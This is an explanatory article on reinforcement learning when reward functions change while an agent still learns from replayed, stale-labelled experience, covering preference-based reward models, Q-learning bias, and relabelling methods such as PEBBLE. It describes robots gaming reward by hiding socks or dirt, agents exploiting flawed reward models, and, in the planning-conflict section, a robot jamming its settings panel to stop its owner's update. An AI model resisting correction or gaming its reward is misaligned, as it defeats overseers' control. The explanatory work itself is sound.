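# Conflict between learned utility functions and continued learning from experience in reinforcement learning

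## Rewards, utilities and replayed experience

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a number that scores what it does. Sometimes the scoring rule changes partway through, and the agent may keep learning from experience it gathered or scored under the old rule. The old and new rules can favour different behaviour. No established field covers this problem under one name, though engineers speak of stale or non-stationary rewards.

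The owner of a household cleaning robot might first teach it that a room is clean when nothing lies on the floor, and the robot might find that the quickest way to score well is to push socks under the sofa. A month later the owner notices and changes the rule so that only socks in the laundry basket count. By then the robot's memory holds thousands of recorded steps in which pushing a sock under the sofa earned full marks. Its learning method keeps using those records, so much of its training data still conflicts with the new rule.

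### Reward, value and utility

A reward function scores a single step or outcome. A programmer may write it by hand, or an algorithm may learn it from data. A value function estimates the total reward that will follow from a state or an action, using a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, to give later rewards less weight. When the estimate is for taking action a in state s, researchers call the function a Q-function and write it Q(s, a). An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. If the agent has a good Q-function, its policy can be to take the action with the highest estimate.

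Suppose one sock lies on the floor. The robot can push it under the sofa, which takes one step and ends the job, or it can take two steps to pick the sock up and drop it in the basket. The owner's first reward function gives 1 for pushing, 0 for picking up and 1 for dropping the sock in the basket. With γ at 0.9, pushing has a value of 1 and picking up has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the robot pushes. The owner's correction changes only the reward for pushing, from 1 to 0. The value of pushing falls to 0 and the value of picking up stays at 0.9, so the best policy switches to the basket. Picking up the sock earns no reward itself, so its value comes entirely from the reward for then dropping the sock in the basket.

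A utility function scores a whole history or a whole state of the world. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) defines it as a function that assigns every finite history of actions and observations a number between 0 and 1. For example, the owner could give a day a score of 1 if, by the end of it, all the socks are in the basket and the robot has vacuumed each room exactly once, and 0 otherwise. An agent with such a function plans by predicting the histories that its possible actions would produce and choosing the action with the highest expected score.

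A discounted sum of rewards scores a whole history, so it is one utility function among many. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses this fact to extend AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises reward, to a much wider class of utility functions. The paper relates this work to Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", the view that maximising a cumulative sum of scalar rewards can capture everything people mean by goals. Formal results on when the hypothesis holds typically assume that the present state contains all the information that matters for the future, an assumption Wyeth and Hutter's agents cannot rely on.

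### Fitting a reward model to human comparisons

A reward function for a task such as cleaning a table is hard to write because it must be computed from the robot's sensor data. Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave this example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), and instead used human judgements to train agents for simulated robotics and Atari games. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, declared a tie, or declined to compare them. A neural network, called a reward model, learned to assign rewards to single steps so that the clips people preferred got higher totals. The agent trained on the model's latest rewards while people compared clips of its new behaviour, and their judgements were used to update the model. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

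The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise preferences into scores. If R₁ and R₂ are the summed rewards of two clips, the probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

If two clips have equal reward sums, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of 3 to about 95%. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings similarly predicts who wins. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also allowed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people still make mistakes even when one clip is far better.

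The formula depends only on the gap between R₁ and R₂. Adding a constant c to every reward raises the total for a clip of n steps by n × c, so the predicted preference between two clips of equal length stays the same. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a maze where each step earns −1 until the agent reaches the goal, so the best policy is to get there fast. Changing the reward per step to +1 leaves the predicted preferences between clips of equal length unchanged, but the best policy is now to avoid the goal. Comparisons between clips of different lengths would help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that unlimited comparisons of clips of any length determine the reward of every step that can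 occur, if people choose as the formula predicts. Reward models for language models commonly score a whole answer with one number, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that only the gap between scores matters there too.

This freedom can cause a problem for an agent with a memory. Suppose engineers refit the reward model and the new version scores every step 10 points higher than the old one. Both versions predict the same preference between any two clips of equal length. But if the memory mixes their labels, a step recorded after the refit has a reward 10 points higher than an identical step recorded before it. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their model's rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread, which should limit such jumps.

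Knox and colleagues also doubt that people judge a clip by its summed reward. In one of their examples, a car in the first clip is speeding towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, while a car in the second escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because it ends before the crash, but most viewers would probably favour the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how far each action falls short of the best one available. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) argues that, if so, a reward model fitted in the usual way learns an approximation of this shortfall. The shortfall is a difference between two values, and for the corrected sock robot it would be exactly 0 for picking up and −0.9 for pushing. Reward and value may therefore be much harder to separate in a trained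 reward model than in the definitions.

### Experience replay and the Q-learning update

Experience replay, which dates from work by Lin in 1992, lets an agent learn from the same step more than once. This is useful because interaction is often slow or expensive. After each action, the agent stores a record (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer. The record contains the agent's state, the action it took, the reward it received and the state that came next. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) describes the usual design, in which the buffer has a fixed size, often a million steps, and each new record replaces the oldest once it is full. The learner then samples records uniformly at random.

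Q-learning, a standard method for learning a Q-function, applies this update to every record it draws:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state, and the learning rate α sets how far the forecast moves. The learner shifts its old forecast part of the way towards the sum of the reward it received and the best discounted forecast from the next state. In the version of the algorithm in *Convergence Results For Q-Learning With Experience Replay* (2021), the agent acts, updates from the live step and stores it. At fixed intervals, it also runs a batch of updates on randomly chosen stored steps. Live and replayed updates use the same formula, and in a replayed update r is the number the agent stored when it first took the step.

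Replaying old experience slows the sock robot's adjustment to the owner's correction. Suppose the owner has just made the correction, the robot's forecast for pushing is still 1, and α is 0.5. A new push earns 0, so the forecast drops to 0.5. The learner then draws an old push from the buffer, with r = 1, and the forecast rises to 0.75. Over many draws, the forecast averages the fraction of stored pushes that predate the correction. While that fraction is above 0.9, pushing still has a higher average forecast than the basket's 0.9. Each of those old records has a stale reward label, which is a stored reward that differs from what the current reward function would give the same step. In a buffer of a million steps, the last stale label leaves only after a million new steps, unless engineers recompute the stored rewards with the current function, which is called relabelling.

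Old records are worth keeping mostly because they greatly reduce the amount of new data the learner needs. The learner can use each record many times, and drawing records at random breaks up the runs of near-identical consecutive steps that make a neural network's training unstable. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, singles out these two advantages. *Reinforcement Learning in R* (2018) adds that replay can pass the effect of a reward back to the preceding step without new experience. When the robot first drops a sock in the basket, only the forecast for dropping goes up. Without replay, the forecast for picking up stays at 0 until the robot next picks up a sock. Replaying the stored pick-up raises that forecast sooner.

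Replay depends on off-policy learning. An on-policy method learns only from the behaviour of the current policy, whereas an off-policy method can also learn from the behaviour of other or earlier policies. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the two differ in which next action's value the update passes back. Suppose the robot has picked up a sock and, as a random experiment, drops it on the floor again. An on-policy update would lower the value of picking up the sock, because the policy did choose to drop it. Q-learning takes the maximum over the next actions, so it values picking up the sock by the best thing the robot could have done next, which was to put it in the basket. The records in a replay buffer come from older versions of the policy, and Q-learning can use them because its update doesn't depend on which action the policy chose next.

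Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual trade-off between on-policy training, which tends to be more stable, and off-policy training, which learns more from each step. They also warn that a changing reward model makes the agent's training setting non-stationary, which its learning method has to handle. Christiano and colleagues shared this concern and chose policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, because researchers had already used them successfully with changing rewards.

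The maximum in the off-policy update corrects for actions that an older policy chose, but not for rewards that an older reward function assigned. An on-policy learner avoids most of these outdated rewards by discarding old steps, so it needs more data. Even then, it may keep a value function learned from the old rewards, which takes time to unlearn.

### Training conflict and planning conflict

The sock robot so far has what one can call a training conflict, in which a learner trains on data that its current values would score differently. The conflict requires no foresight. The robot has no model of its owner and cannot represent the possibility that its rewards might change. It applies an update rule to the numbers it draws, some of which are out of date.

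A planning conflict arises when an agent's current utility function favors preventing a built-in update, which is a change to that function prescribed by the agent's own design. Suppose a cleaning robot has a model of the future that includes its owner, and plans two ten-minute sessions. Pushing a sock under the sofa takes one minute and carrying it to the basket takes two. The robot's current utility function counts socks off the floor, but between the sessions the owner will replace it with one that counts only socks in the basket. If the robot allows the change, it predicts ten socks off the floor in the first session and five in the second, for a total of fifteen. If it spends one minute of the first session jamming its settings panel, it predicts nine and then ten, for a total of nineteen. The robot therefore chooses to jam the panel, and would do so as long as jamming took less than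 five minutes. The new utility function would give that plan a score of zero, but the robot still chooses by the current one.

Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calls this an "inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition". The problem requires an agent that predicts the update, uses its present utility function to evaluate what happens afterwards, and can act to block or steer the change. It does not require a replay buffer, so the planning robot would still have a reason to jam the panel if its memory were emptied. The simple Q-learner would never consider the panel, but its old labels are enough to send it back to the sofa.

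## A small learner with rewards from two reward functions

The sock robot's forecast for pushing settled near the average of its old and corrected labels. The same averaging happens in a tabular learner, which stores a separate forecast for every state and action instead of using a neural network, so we can calculate which policy such a learner ends up with and how much reward that policy can lose.

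### The averaged reward

Suppose the buffer contains labels from several versions of the reward function, r₁, r₂ and so on. Let w_k(s, a) be the share of the learner's samples of action a in state s that have a label from version k. The shares for each state and action add up to 1, and the average label is

r̄(s, a) = Σ w_k(s, a) · r_k(s, a)

where the sum runs over the versions. If 30% of the robot's sampled pushes have the old label of 1 and the rest have the new label of 0, then r̄ for pushing is 0.3.

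Over many draws, the label in the Q-learning update averages r̄(s, a), so the average target for the forecast is

r̄(s, a) + γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)]

where E stands for the average over the next states in the samples. A learner whose labels had all come from r̄ would have exactly the same average target. The mixed buffer therefore teaches the optimal Q-function for r̄, even if r̄ matches none of the reward functions that anyone wrote. Only one table of forecasts can be the end point, because the average update shrinks the largest gap between any two tables to at most γ times its former size.

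Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, proved this for a learner whose rewards in each round are genuine with a fixed probability and otherwise come from an attacker. The forecasts converge, with probability 1, to the optimal Q-function for the average of the genuine and attacker's rewards, weighted by their probabilities. The proof takes a few lines because the learner is in effect running ordinary Q-learning in an environment that differs only in its rewards. It requires a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace, such as 1/n at the nth update. With a constant learning rate, the forecasts keep fluctuating around these values.

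Maity and Mitra's learner gets fresh samples in every round, whereas a replay buffer may hold few records of some actions and none of others. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) analyzes a learner that samples only from a fixed buffer. The learner's value estimates converge to the optimal values for an environment in which the probability of each next state equals its frequency in the records. If the buffer has no record of an action in some state, the estimate for that action in that state stays at its initial value.

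### A limit on the loss

The policy that is best for r̄ may be poor under the current reward function r, but it can't be very poor if the two are close. Suppose r̄ and r differ by at most ε for every state and action. If the agent follows any fixed policy, switching from one reward function to the other changes its total discounted reward by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ)

Let π* be the best policy for r, and π̄ the best for r̄, which is the one the agent learns. Write V(π, r) for the total discounted reward of policy π under r. Then

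V(π*, r) ≤ V(π*, r̄) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ V(π̄, r̄) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ V(π̄, r) + 2ε/(1 − γ)

The first and last steps each replace one reward function with the other, and the middle step holds because no policy does better than π̄ under r̄. The agent therefore loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) proves a bound of the same form for agents that train before receiving the reward function.

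With ε at 0.05, the loss is at most 1 when γ is 0.9 and at most 10 when γ is 0.99. An agent can lose this much. Suppose two actions both lead back to the same state, and the current reward is 0.1 for one and 0 for the other. If stale labels bring both averages to 0.05, the forecasts tie. An agent that then always chooses the action with reward 0 loses 0.1 at every step, which adds up to 1 when γ is 0.9.

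In many cases, small errors in the reward labels do no harm because the best action still has the highest value. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) shows how small the errors must be to guarantee this. If g is the smallest gap in any state between the values of the best and second-best actions, and every label is off by less than (1 − γ) · g / 2, Q-learning eventually settles on the correct policy. With γ at 0.9 and g at 0.2, the labels can be off by almost 0.01. The guarantee holds even if an attacker chooses each error based on the agent's current value estimates, so it also covers a buffer whose mix of labels keeps changing. Much larger errors are often harmless too.

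Even a small share of stale labels can mislead the learner if the old rewards were on a much larger scale. In an example from Maity and Mitra, the correct action earns a positive reward and the wrong one earns its negative. If those rewards are 1 and −1, but 1% of the labels are instead −C for the correct action and C for the wrong one, the learner prefers the wrong action once C exceeds 99. They propose keeping a history of the labels for each action and clipping the extreme ones before averaging. This works when bad labels are a small minority, but just after a change of reward function, most of the labels in the buffer are stale and the correct ones are the outliers.

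### Three worked examples

A cleaning robot can finish a job by hiding the dirt under a rug or by cleaning it up. Its buffer holds 900 records of hiding dirt, each with a label of 1. The owner then cuts the reward for hiding to 0, while cleaning is worth 0.5. If the buffer keeps all its records and the learner samples them evenly, the forecast for hiding after n new trials is about

900 / (900 + n)

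This falls below 0.5 only when n exceeds 900, so the robot has to hide dirt more than 900 further times before it prefers to clean. Practising cleaning doesn't speed this up, because it adds no new labels for hiding. If cleaning were worth only 0.1, the robot would have to hide dirt more than 8,100 further times.

A learner without a buffer and with a constant learning rate of 0.5 would prefer to clean after only two new trials of hiding. But a learner with a rate of 1/n would be as slow as the one with the buffer, and emptying the buffer would not help it, because its forecast is already the average of every label it has received.

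Stale labels can also cause a mistake at a step whose own labels are all correct. Suppose the robot can open a cupboard and then shove the dirt inside. Opening the cupboard has always earned 0. Shoving the dirt in used to earn 1 and now earns 0, but 75% of its labels are stale, so its forecast is 0.75. With γ at 0.9, the forecast for opening the cupboard is

0 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675

The robot opens the cupboard, which is now worth nothing, even though it could instead do something correctly valued at 0.6. An engineer who inspected the records of that decision would find no wrong label, because the error comes from the following step. The error shrinks by a factor of γ with each step back. It can still make the robot reject an alternative worth 0.6 as far back as two steps before the shove when γ is 0.9, and 22 steps before it when γ is 0.99.

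Trouble can arise even when the old and new reward functions agree about which action is best. Say the owner used to give 10 for vacuuming (A) and 8 for sweeping (B), and then switches to a smaller scale, with 1 for vacuuming and 0.8 for sweeping. The robot goes on vacuuming, as it should, so vacuuming collects most of the new labels while sweeping keeps its old ones. If 90% of the labels for vacuuming are new and 90% of those for sweeping are old, the averages are

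- vacuuming: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9
- sweeping: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.28

The robot now sweeps, although neither reward function favoured sweeping. As long as all the labels for sweeping are old, the robot switches to it once more than about 22% of the labels for vacuuming are new. It then starts to collect new labels for sweeping too, and the average for sweeping falls until vacuuming looks better again. The robot may go back and forth like this for a long time, losing 0.2 on every job it does by sweeping.

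### When stale labels do harm

Stale labels make a tabular learner settle on a worse policy only if all of the following are true:

1. The reward function changed after the agent stored some of its records.
2. The learner reuses the old labels without relabelling them.
3. The errors left after averaging, including those passed back from later steps, are large enough to change which action ranks first in some state.
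4. The old reward functions favoured a different policy, or the share of old labels varies from one action or state to another.

The last condition matters because a fixed policy's total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards along the way. If every action in every state has the same mix of labels, a policy's value under r̄ is the average of its values under the separate versions. A policy that is best under every version is then also best under r̄. Any other policy with the same value under r̄ must tie with it under each version in the mix, including the current one.

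Mixing rewards from rescaled versions of the same function is therefore harmless if the proportions are the same for every job. If the robot's records of vacuuming and sweeping had the same proportion of old labels, vacuuming would still rank above sweeping, whatever that proportion was. Adding a constant to every reward is riskier because it can change how long it is best for a job to last, as in the maze where a positive reward per step made it best to avoid the goal.

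Another harmless case is an even mix of versions that differ only by potential-based shaping. Engineers use shaping to speed up learning. They add a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, where the potential Φ gives every state a score. For example, Φ could be higher when the robot is nearer the laundry basket. The bonuses along a path cancel out, apart from an amount that depends only on the starting state, so they don't change which policy is best. Averaging several such bonuses in the same proportions everywhere gives another bonus of this form, whose potential is the average of theirs.

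But a learning agent rarely produces an even mix. Its policy changes along with its rewards, and most of the new labels go to the actions it currently prefers. The bonuses then no longer cancel, because consecutive steps may get bonuses from different potentials.

Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested shaping that changed during training. A small language model turned an operator's instructions into weights on five features of the state, such as how close the agents were to their targets, and the weighted sum served as the potential. The agents trained for 100,000 episodes with a buffer of 5,000 episodes. In one task, three agents had to cover three landmarks. They succeeded 74.4% of the time with no shaping and 15.2% when the language model reissued the weights every episode. When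 each update moved the weights only a fifth of the way towards the language model's new values, success rose to 86.7%. The bonuses were about 5% of the size of the ordinary rewards, so their size can't explain the drop to 15.2%.

The other results were milder. In a foraging task that the agents almost never solved without shaping, they succeeded 95.0% of the time with weights that changed every episode. In a simple StarCraft battle, their win rate fell from 98.8% to 96.4%. In the landmark task, a learner that simply added the agents' forecasts dropped only from 80.0% to 75.2%. Keddouri and colleagues did not run a version with relabelled records or a smaller buffer, so it is unclear how much of the collapse came from stale labels and how much from rewards that changed faster than the agents could learn.

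### Changing which records the learner samples

The shares in r̄ are shares of the records the learner samples, which may differ from the shares in the buffer. An engineer can therefore change the policy by adjusting the sampling, without altering any labels. If the robot with 900 old records of hiding dirt sampled each new record ten times as often as each old one, its policy would change after just over 90 new trials.

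In *Replay For Safety*, Szlak and Shamir (2021) studied this effect and used it deliberately. At each step, their learner replays a stored record with probability v and otherwise takes a new step in the environment. They proved that the forecasts converge if the probabilities of replaying each record settle, the learner keeps trying every action, and its learning rate shrinks suitably. The forecasts converge to the optimal Q-function for an altered environment, whose rewards and transitions are averages over what the learner samples, so replaying a fall more often than it happens makes falling more likely in that environment.

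Their proof relies on a lemma about learners whose average update changes over time but approaches a limit. The lemma also applies when a buffer gradually loses its old labels. If the learner keeps sampling every action, its forecasts approach the correct ones as the share of old labels goes to zero.

In the first experiment, an agent crossed a grid of 4 by 5 cells to reach a goal with a reward of 150. Some moves along the short route gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.6 and −100 with probability 0.4, an average of 20, and other moves gave −1. Ordinary Q-learning took the short route. The modified learner replayed a record half the time. It favoured records of actions whose rewards varied widely and, among those, records of the worst outcomes. After 50,000 episodes, it took a longer route around the risky moves.

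Every label in that buffer was correct, but the learner sampled the bad outcomes too often. In the extreme case that their theory covers, nearly all the variation in reward comes from one action, and half of that action's sampled rewards are the worst possible. A risky move would then have an average reward of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−100) = −40.

The second experiment put the agent beside a cliff. Falling off carried a penalty of 12, and each move had a one-in-ten chance of going in a random direction. The agent using ordinary Q-learning walked along the edge, while the one using the modified learner kept further away. Two earlier methods for safe learning each found a safe route in only one of the two grids. Szlak and Shamir describe the loss in expected reward as slight but give no figures for it.

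### A driving agent's log, with and without its penalties

*D'BEAST*, a study of simulated driving, shows the effect of changing only the labels while keeping the records the same. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) trained a tabular Q-learner in the simulator CARLA. Every 0.2 seconds, the agent chose one of nine combinations of steering and pedals. It received rewards for progress and for reaching the goal, and penalties of 100 for leaving the road and 1 for minor hazards such as touching the edge of the lane. Training had six stages, from a straight road to a 232-metre loop with four junctions, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian.

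The researchers logged every update, then replayed each stage's log in its original order from the same starting table. One replay used the full log and reproduced the trained agent exactly. Another left out all records of hazards, and a third kept those records but removed their penalties. The third replay is like training on labels from an older reward function that had not yet penalised the hazards. The researchers then tested each policy from 40 new starting positions and counted how often it reached the goal.

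| Stage | Full log | Hazard records left out | Penalties removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In three stages the penalties made almost no difference, even though hazard records were 19% to 32% of the updates. In the loop and pedestrian stages, keeping hazard records with the wrong labels was much worse than having none. An agent that learns from a crash without its penalty still learns that the action made some progress, and may come to prefer it. In the full task, the agent's success fell to zero even though the edits covered only the last 1,200 episodes and the starting table held everything the agent had learned earlier.

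Discarding records can also backfire. In a small cliff-walking problem from the same study, an agent trained on the full log learned a value of about −109 for the move off the cliff. Without the records of falling, its estimate for that move stayed at the initial value of 0, and it kept walking off the cliff until time ran out. When the log kept those records but left out the penalties, the agent still made the safe first move.

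Irfan and colleagues also examined 47 decisions made shortly before one of the edited policies failed. For each decision, they searched for the smallest group of hazard records that would change the trained agent's choice if the records were removed or lost their penalties. In 46 cases, altering a group of records in this way made the agent choose the failing policy's action. In 25 of the 47, altering a single record was enough to change its choice.

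One of those single records came from training episode 435, when the agent drove straight on with the throttle open and left the road. The trained agent preferred to brake and steer left there by a margin of 6.14. Without the record, it preferred to drive straight on by 1.49. With the record but without its penalty, it still preferred to brake, but only by 0.48. Leaving the road had ended the episode, which cut off all further reward and lowered the forecast even without a penalty. The agent can therefore still learn something useful about what happens next from a record with a stale label.

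One record can matter so much because many of the agent's choices were nearly ties. In test drives, the median gap between its two highest forecasts was 0.009. With the agent's γ of 0.98, the guarantee from Zhang and colleagues would cover a gap that small only if label errors were no larger than 0.00009. The study trained each stage only once and had no control run that removed an equal number of ordinary records, so part of the drop in the full task may come from the number of edits alone. A car that actually trained without the penalties would also have driven differently and gathered different records, which replaying a fixed log cannot show.

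## Simulated robots that relabel their stored experience

When the driving agent's log lost its penalties, its records of where the car had gone were still correct. Changing the reward function likewise makes only the reward label in a stored step outdated, because the state, the action and the next state remain true. Relabelling replaces only the reward label. In the buffer with 900 old records of hiding dirt, all 900 labels would become 0. The average label would be correct at once, and the robot could learn to prefer cleaning without having to hide any more dirt.

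Engineers can relabel stored experience only if the reward function can score an old step using the data in the buffer. A reward model usually can, because its inputs are the agent's observations and sometimes its actions. Relabeling became common in preference-based reinforcement learning, where the reward model learns from comparisons and may change dozens of times in one training run.

### From on-policy learning to recomputed rewards

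In 2017, Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by using on-policy methods without a replay buffer: advantage actor-critic for the Atari games and trust region policy optimisation for the simulated robots. Trust region policy optimisation limits how far one update can move the policy, so the agent can explore too little when its rewards change. The researchers therefore adjusted the method's bonus for random behaviour, the only setting they changed from its usual value. In the Atari games, they also trained the reward model for 200 passes over its first comparisons before the agent began to learn, because an untrained model might teach the agent a bad policy that it could never unlearn.

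A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) reintroduced replay in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine Atari games with a deep version of Q-learning, using up to 6,800 comparisons per game. Each record in their buffer held an observation, an action, a discount factor and the next observation, but no reward. The current reward model computed the reward when the learner needed it, so there were no stored rewards to become outdated.

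This also handled changes in the scale of the rewards. Deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to that scale, so Ibarz and colleagues rescaled the reward model every 100,000 steps to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Because there were no stored labels, rewards on the old and new scales could not mix.

### PEBBLE's algorithm

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, did store rewards, but overwrote all of them whenever the reward model changed. Their robots learned with soft actor-critic, an off-policy method that trains a Q-network and a policy network from a replay buffer. The algorithm works as follows:

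1. **Explore.** The robot acts for 10,000 steps with no feedback. It earns an intrinsic reward of log ‖s − sₖ‖, where sₖ is the k-th closest state to s in the buffer, so unusual states earn more.
2. **Ask.** A teacher compares pairs of short clips from the buffer. The algorithm favours pairs for which the reward model's prediction is close to 50-50.
3. **Refit.** Three small networks, which together form the reward model, train on all the comparisons so far.
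4. **Relabel.** The new reward model recomputes the reward of every step in the buffer.
5. **Act and learn.** The robot takes new steps and stores each with the current model's reward. It also draws random batches from the buffer to update its Q-network and policy. In the locomotion tasks, it goes back to the teacher after 20,000 steps.

The first relabelling makes the biggest change. Before it, the labels reward the robot for reaching unusual states, regardless of the task, so the robot could get as much reward for falling over in a new way as for first trying to walk. Relabelling turns these exploratory steps into training data for the task. An on-policy learner can start from the policy that exploration produced, but it can't reuse the steps.

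In most experiments, the teacher was a program that preferred the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward in three locomotion tasks: a running cheetah, a two-legged walker and a four-legged walker. Lee and colleagues also tested the 2017 approach, updated with a newer on-policy method, and it fell short of that method trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 comparisons. The two approaches differed in exploration and choice of clips as well as in replay, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of relabelling.

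### Two tests of relabelling

A separate experiment on the four-legged walker did isolate the effect of relabelling. The teacher made 1,400 comparisons in 20 sessions of 70, and Lee and colleagues ran each version of the algorithm ten times. Adding relabelling to the basic method improved the robot's returns significantly, and then adding the exploration phase sped up learning and raised the final returns. The paper plots the returns as learning curves without giving figures, and the experiment covers only one task.

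Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when some labels never change. They had a robot take 50,000 random steps and labelled each with the lowest possible reward, 0. They used these steps to pre-train the reward model, then put them in the agent's buffer. With relabelling, the extra data raised the average final return on the two-legged walker from 363 to 931 when a teacher gave numerical ratings.

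When they froze the labels at 0 throughout training, the robots performed worse, though again they plotted the result without giving figures. The zeros were close to the true rewards, since a robot that moves at random earns almost nothing. But small errors can add up over a long task, as they can for a tabular learner. Muslimani and Taylor suggest that the error persists when the labels are frozen, whereas relabelling can reduce it as the reward model improves.

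They combined their method with four algorithms, PEBBLE and three successors from 2022 called RUNE, SURF and MRN, and describe relabelling the whole buffer as a core feature of all four. Relabelling remains in use. Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, trained an agent to run the traffic lights at a simulated junction. A language model compared descriptions of the traffic and chose the one that better met an instruction, such as to cut emissions with little loss of throughput. The agent's reward model received new comparisons every 5,000 steps, and after each update the reward model relabelled every stored step. Throughput ended up close to that achieved by an agent trained on a hand-tuned reward, and emissions were about 65 grams of carbon dioxide per second, compared with 60 for the hand-tuned agent.

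### The cost of computing the rewards again

In *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field, Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024) say the main limitation of PEBBLE's approach is the large amount of computation that relabelling takes. They give no measurements, and a rough count for the four-legged walker suggests that relabelling added little computation there. Assuming the first of the 20 sessions came straight after exploration and the buffer discarded nothing, the buffer held 10,000 steps at the first relabelling and 390,000 at the last, so relabelling required about 4 million reward computations in all. If the robot made one update per step, with PEBBLE's batches of 1,024, it drew nearly 400 million records over the same period, or about a hundred for each reward computed in relabelling.

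Computing a reward each time a stored step was drawn, as Ibarz and colleagues did, would have taken about a hundred times as many computations as relabelling the buffer. This advantage disappears when the buffer is large and the reward model changes often. With a million stored steps and a new reward model every 1,000 steps, relabelling takes 1,000 computations per new step, about the same as computing rewards for each batch of 1,024.

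Relabelling requires no new judgements from the teacher. In the traffic system, the language model made about 20,000 comparisons per run, for $0.10 to $0.20, and a small two-layer network did all the relabelling. Having a large model score every stored step would cost much more.

### Errors in the newest reward model

After relabelling, all the labels agree with the newest reward model, but they may all be wrong. Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from their best run of each game, froze it and used it to train a new agent from scratch. All the rewards in such a run come from one function, so none can be stale. Yet the new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model kept changing, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. It learned to exploit flaws in the reward model, so its predicted reward rose while its real score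 fell.

When feedback continued during training, the annotator could mark down behaviour that exploited the reward model as soon as it became common, and Ibarz and colleagues saw no lasting exploitation. Relabelling helps because a corrected reward model also corrects the rewards of all the exploitative steps in the buffer. But when an update makes the reward model worse, relabelling replaces better labels from earlier versions throughout the buffer.

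One advantage of a mixed buffer is that errors in different versions of the reward model can partly cancel. If the buffer held equal shares of labels from nine versions with independent errors of the same typical size, averaging would cut the error to a third. But successive versions share most of their training data, so their errors are probably similar. PEBBLE gets some of the same benefit without old labels by averaging the outputs of the three networks in its reward model.

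Muslimani and Taylor showed that a bad reward model can corrupt the buffer. They replaced the random steps in their method with steps from a fully trained agent and labelled these with a reward of 0. The method failed on the running cheetah. Relabelling could not fix this because the reward model had also been trained on the false zeros.

Scarce feedback makes such errors more likely. Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *STAR*, a method built on PEBBLE, trace part of the problem to the Bradley-Terry formula. It gives a 100% chance of preferring one clip only if the gap in reward is infinite, so training on a few clear-cut judgements keeps pushing the gap wider. Their remedy is to treat each judgement as having a small probability ε of being wrong. The best gap is then

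log((1 − ε) / ε)

which is about 4.6 when ε is 0.01. They also added a second remedy, which keeps the policy close to actions that a more cautious Q-function favours. This function bases its estimates only on actions in the buffer.

With 100 comparisons, the running cheetah's return was 713.5 with both remedies, 609.2 without the limit on the gap, 579.7 without the constraint on the policy and 491.5 with neither. Bai and colleagues also found that the agents' value estimates exceeded the returns their policies earned by 32% for SURF, 25% for MRN and 7% for the new method. SURF and MRN both relabel their buffers, so stale reward labels are unlikely to explain their overestimates.

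### Old forecasts in the Q-network

Relabelling corrects the reward r in the Q-learning target, but the target also includes γ · max Q(s′, a′), which comes from a network trained on the old rewards. PEBBLE's published algorithm does not reset this network when the reward model changes, so the old value estimates fade only as the agent retrains.

When forecasts are stored in a table, each full round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Cutting that error to a tenth can therefore take 22 rounds when γ is 0.9 and about 230 when γ is 0.99. An error that shifts every forecast by the same amount fades this slowly, but it doesn't change the ranking of actions. Errors that differ between states can mislead the agent, but they usually fade faster. This calculation doesn't hold exactly for a neural network, because updating it for one state also changes its forecasts for others.

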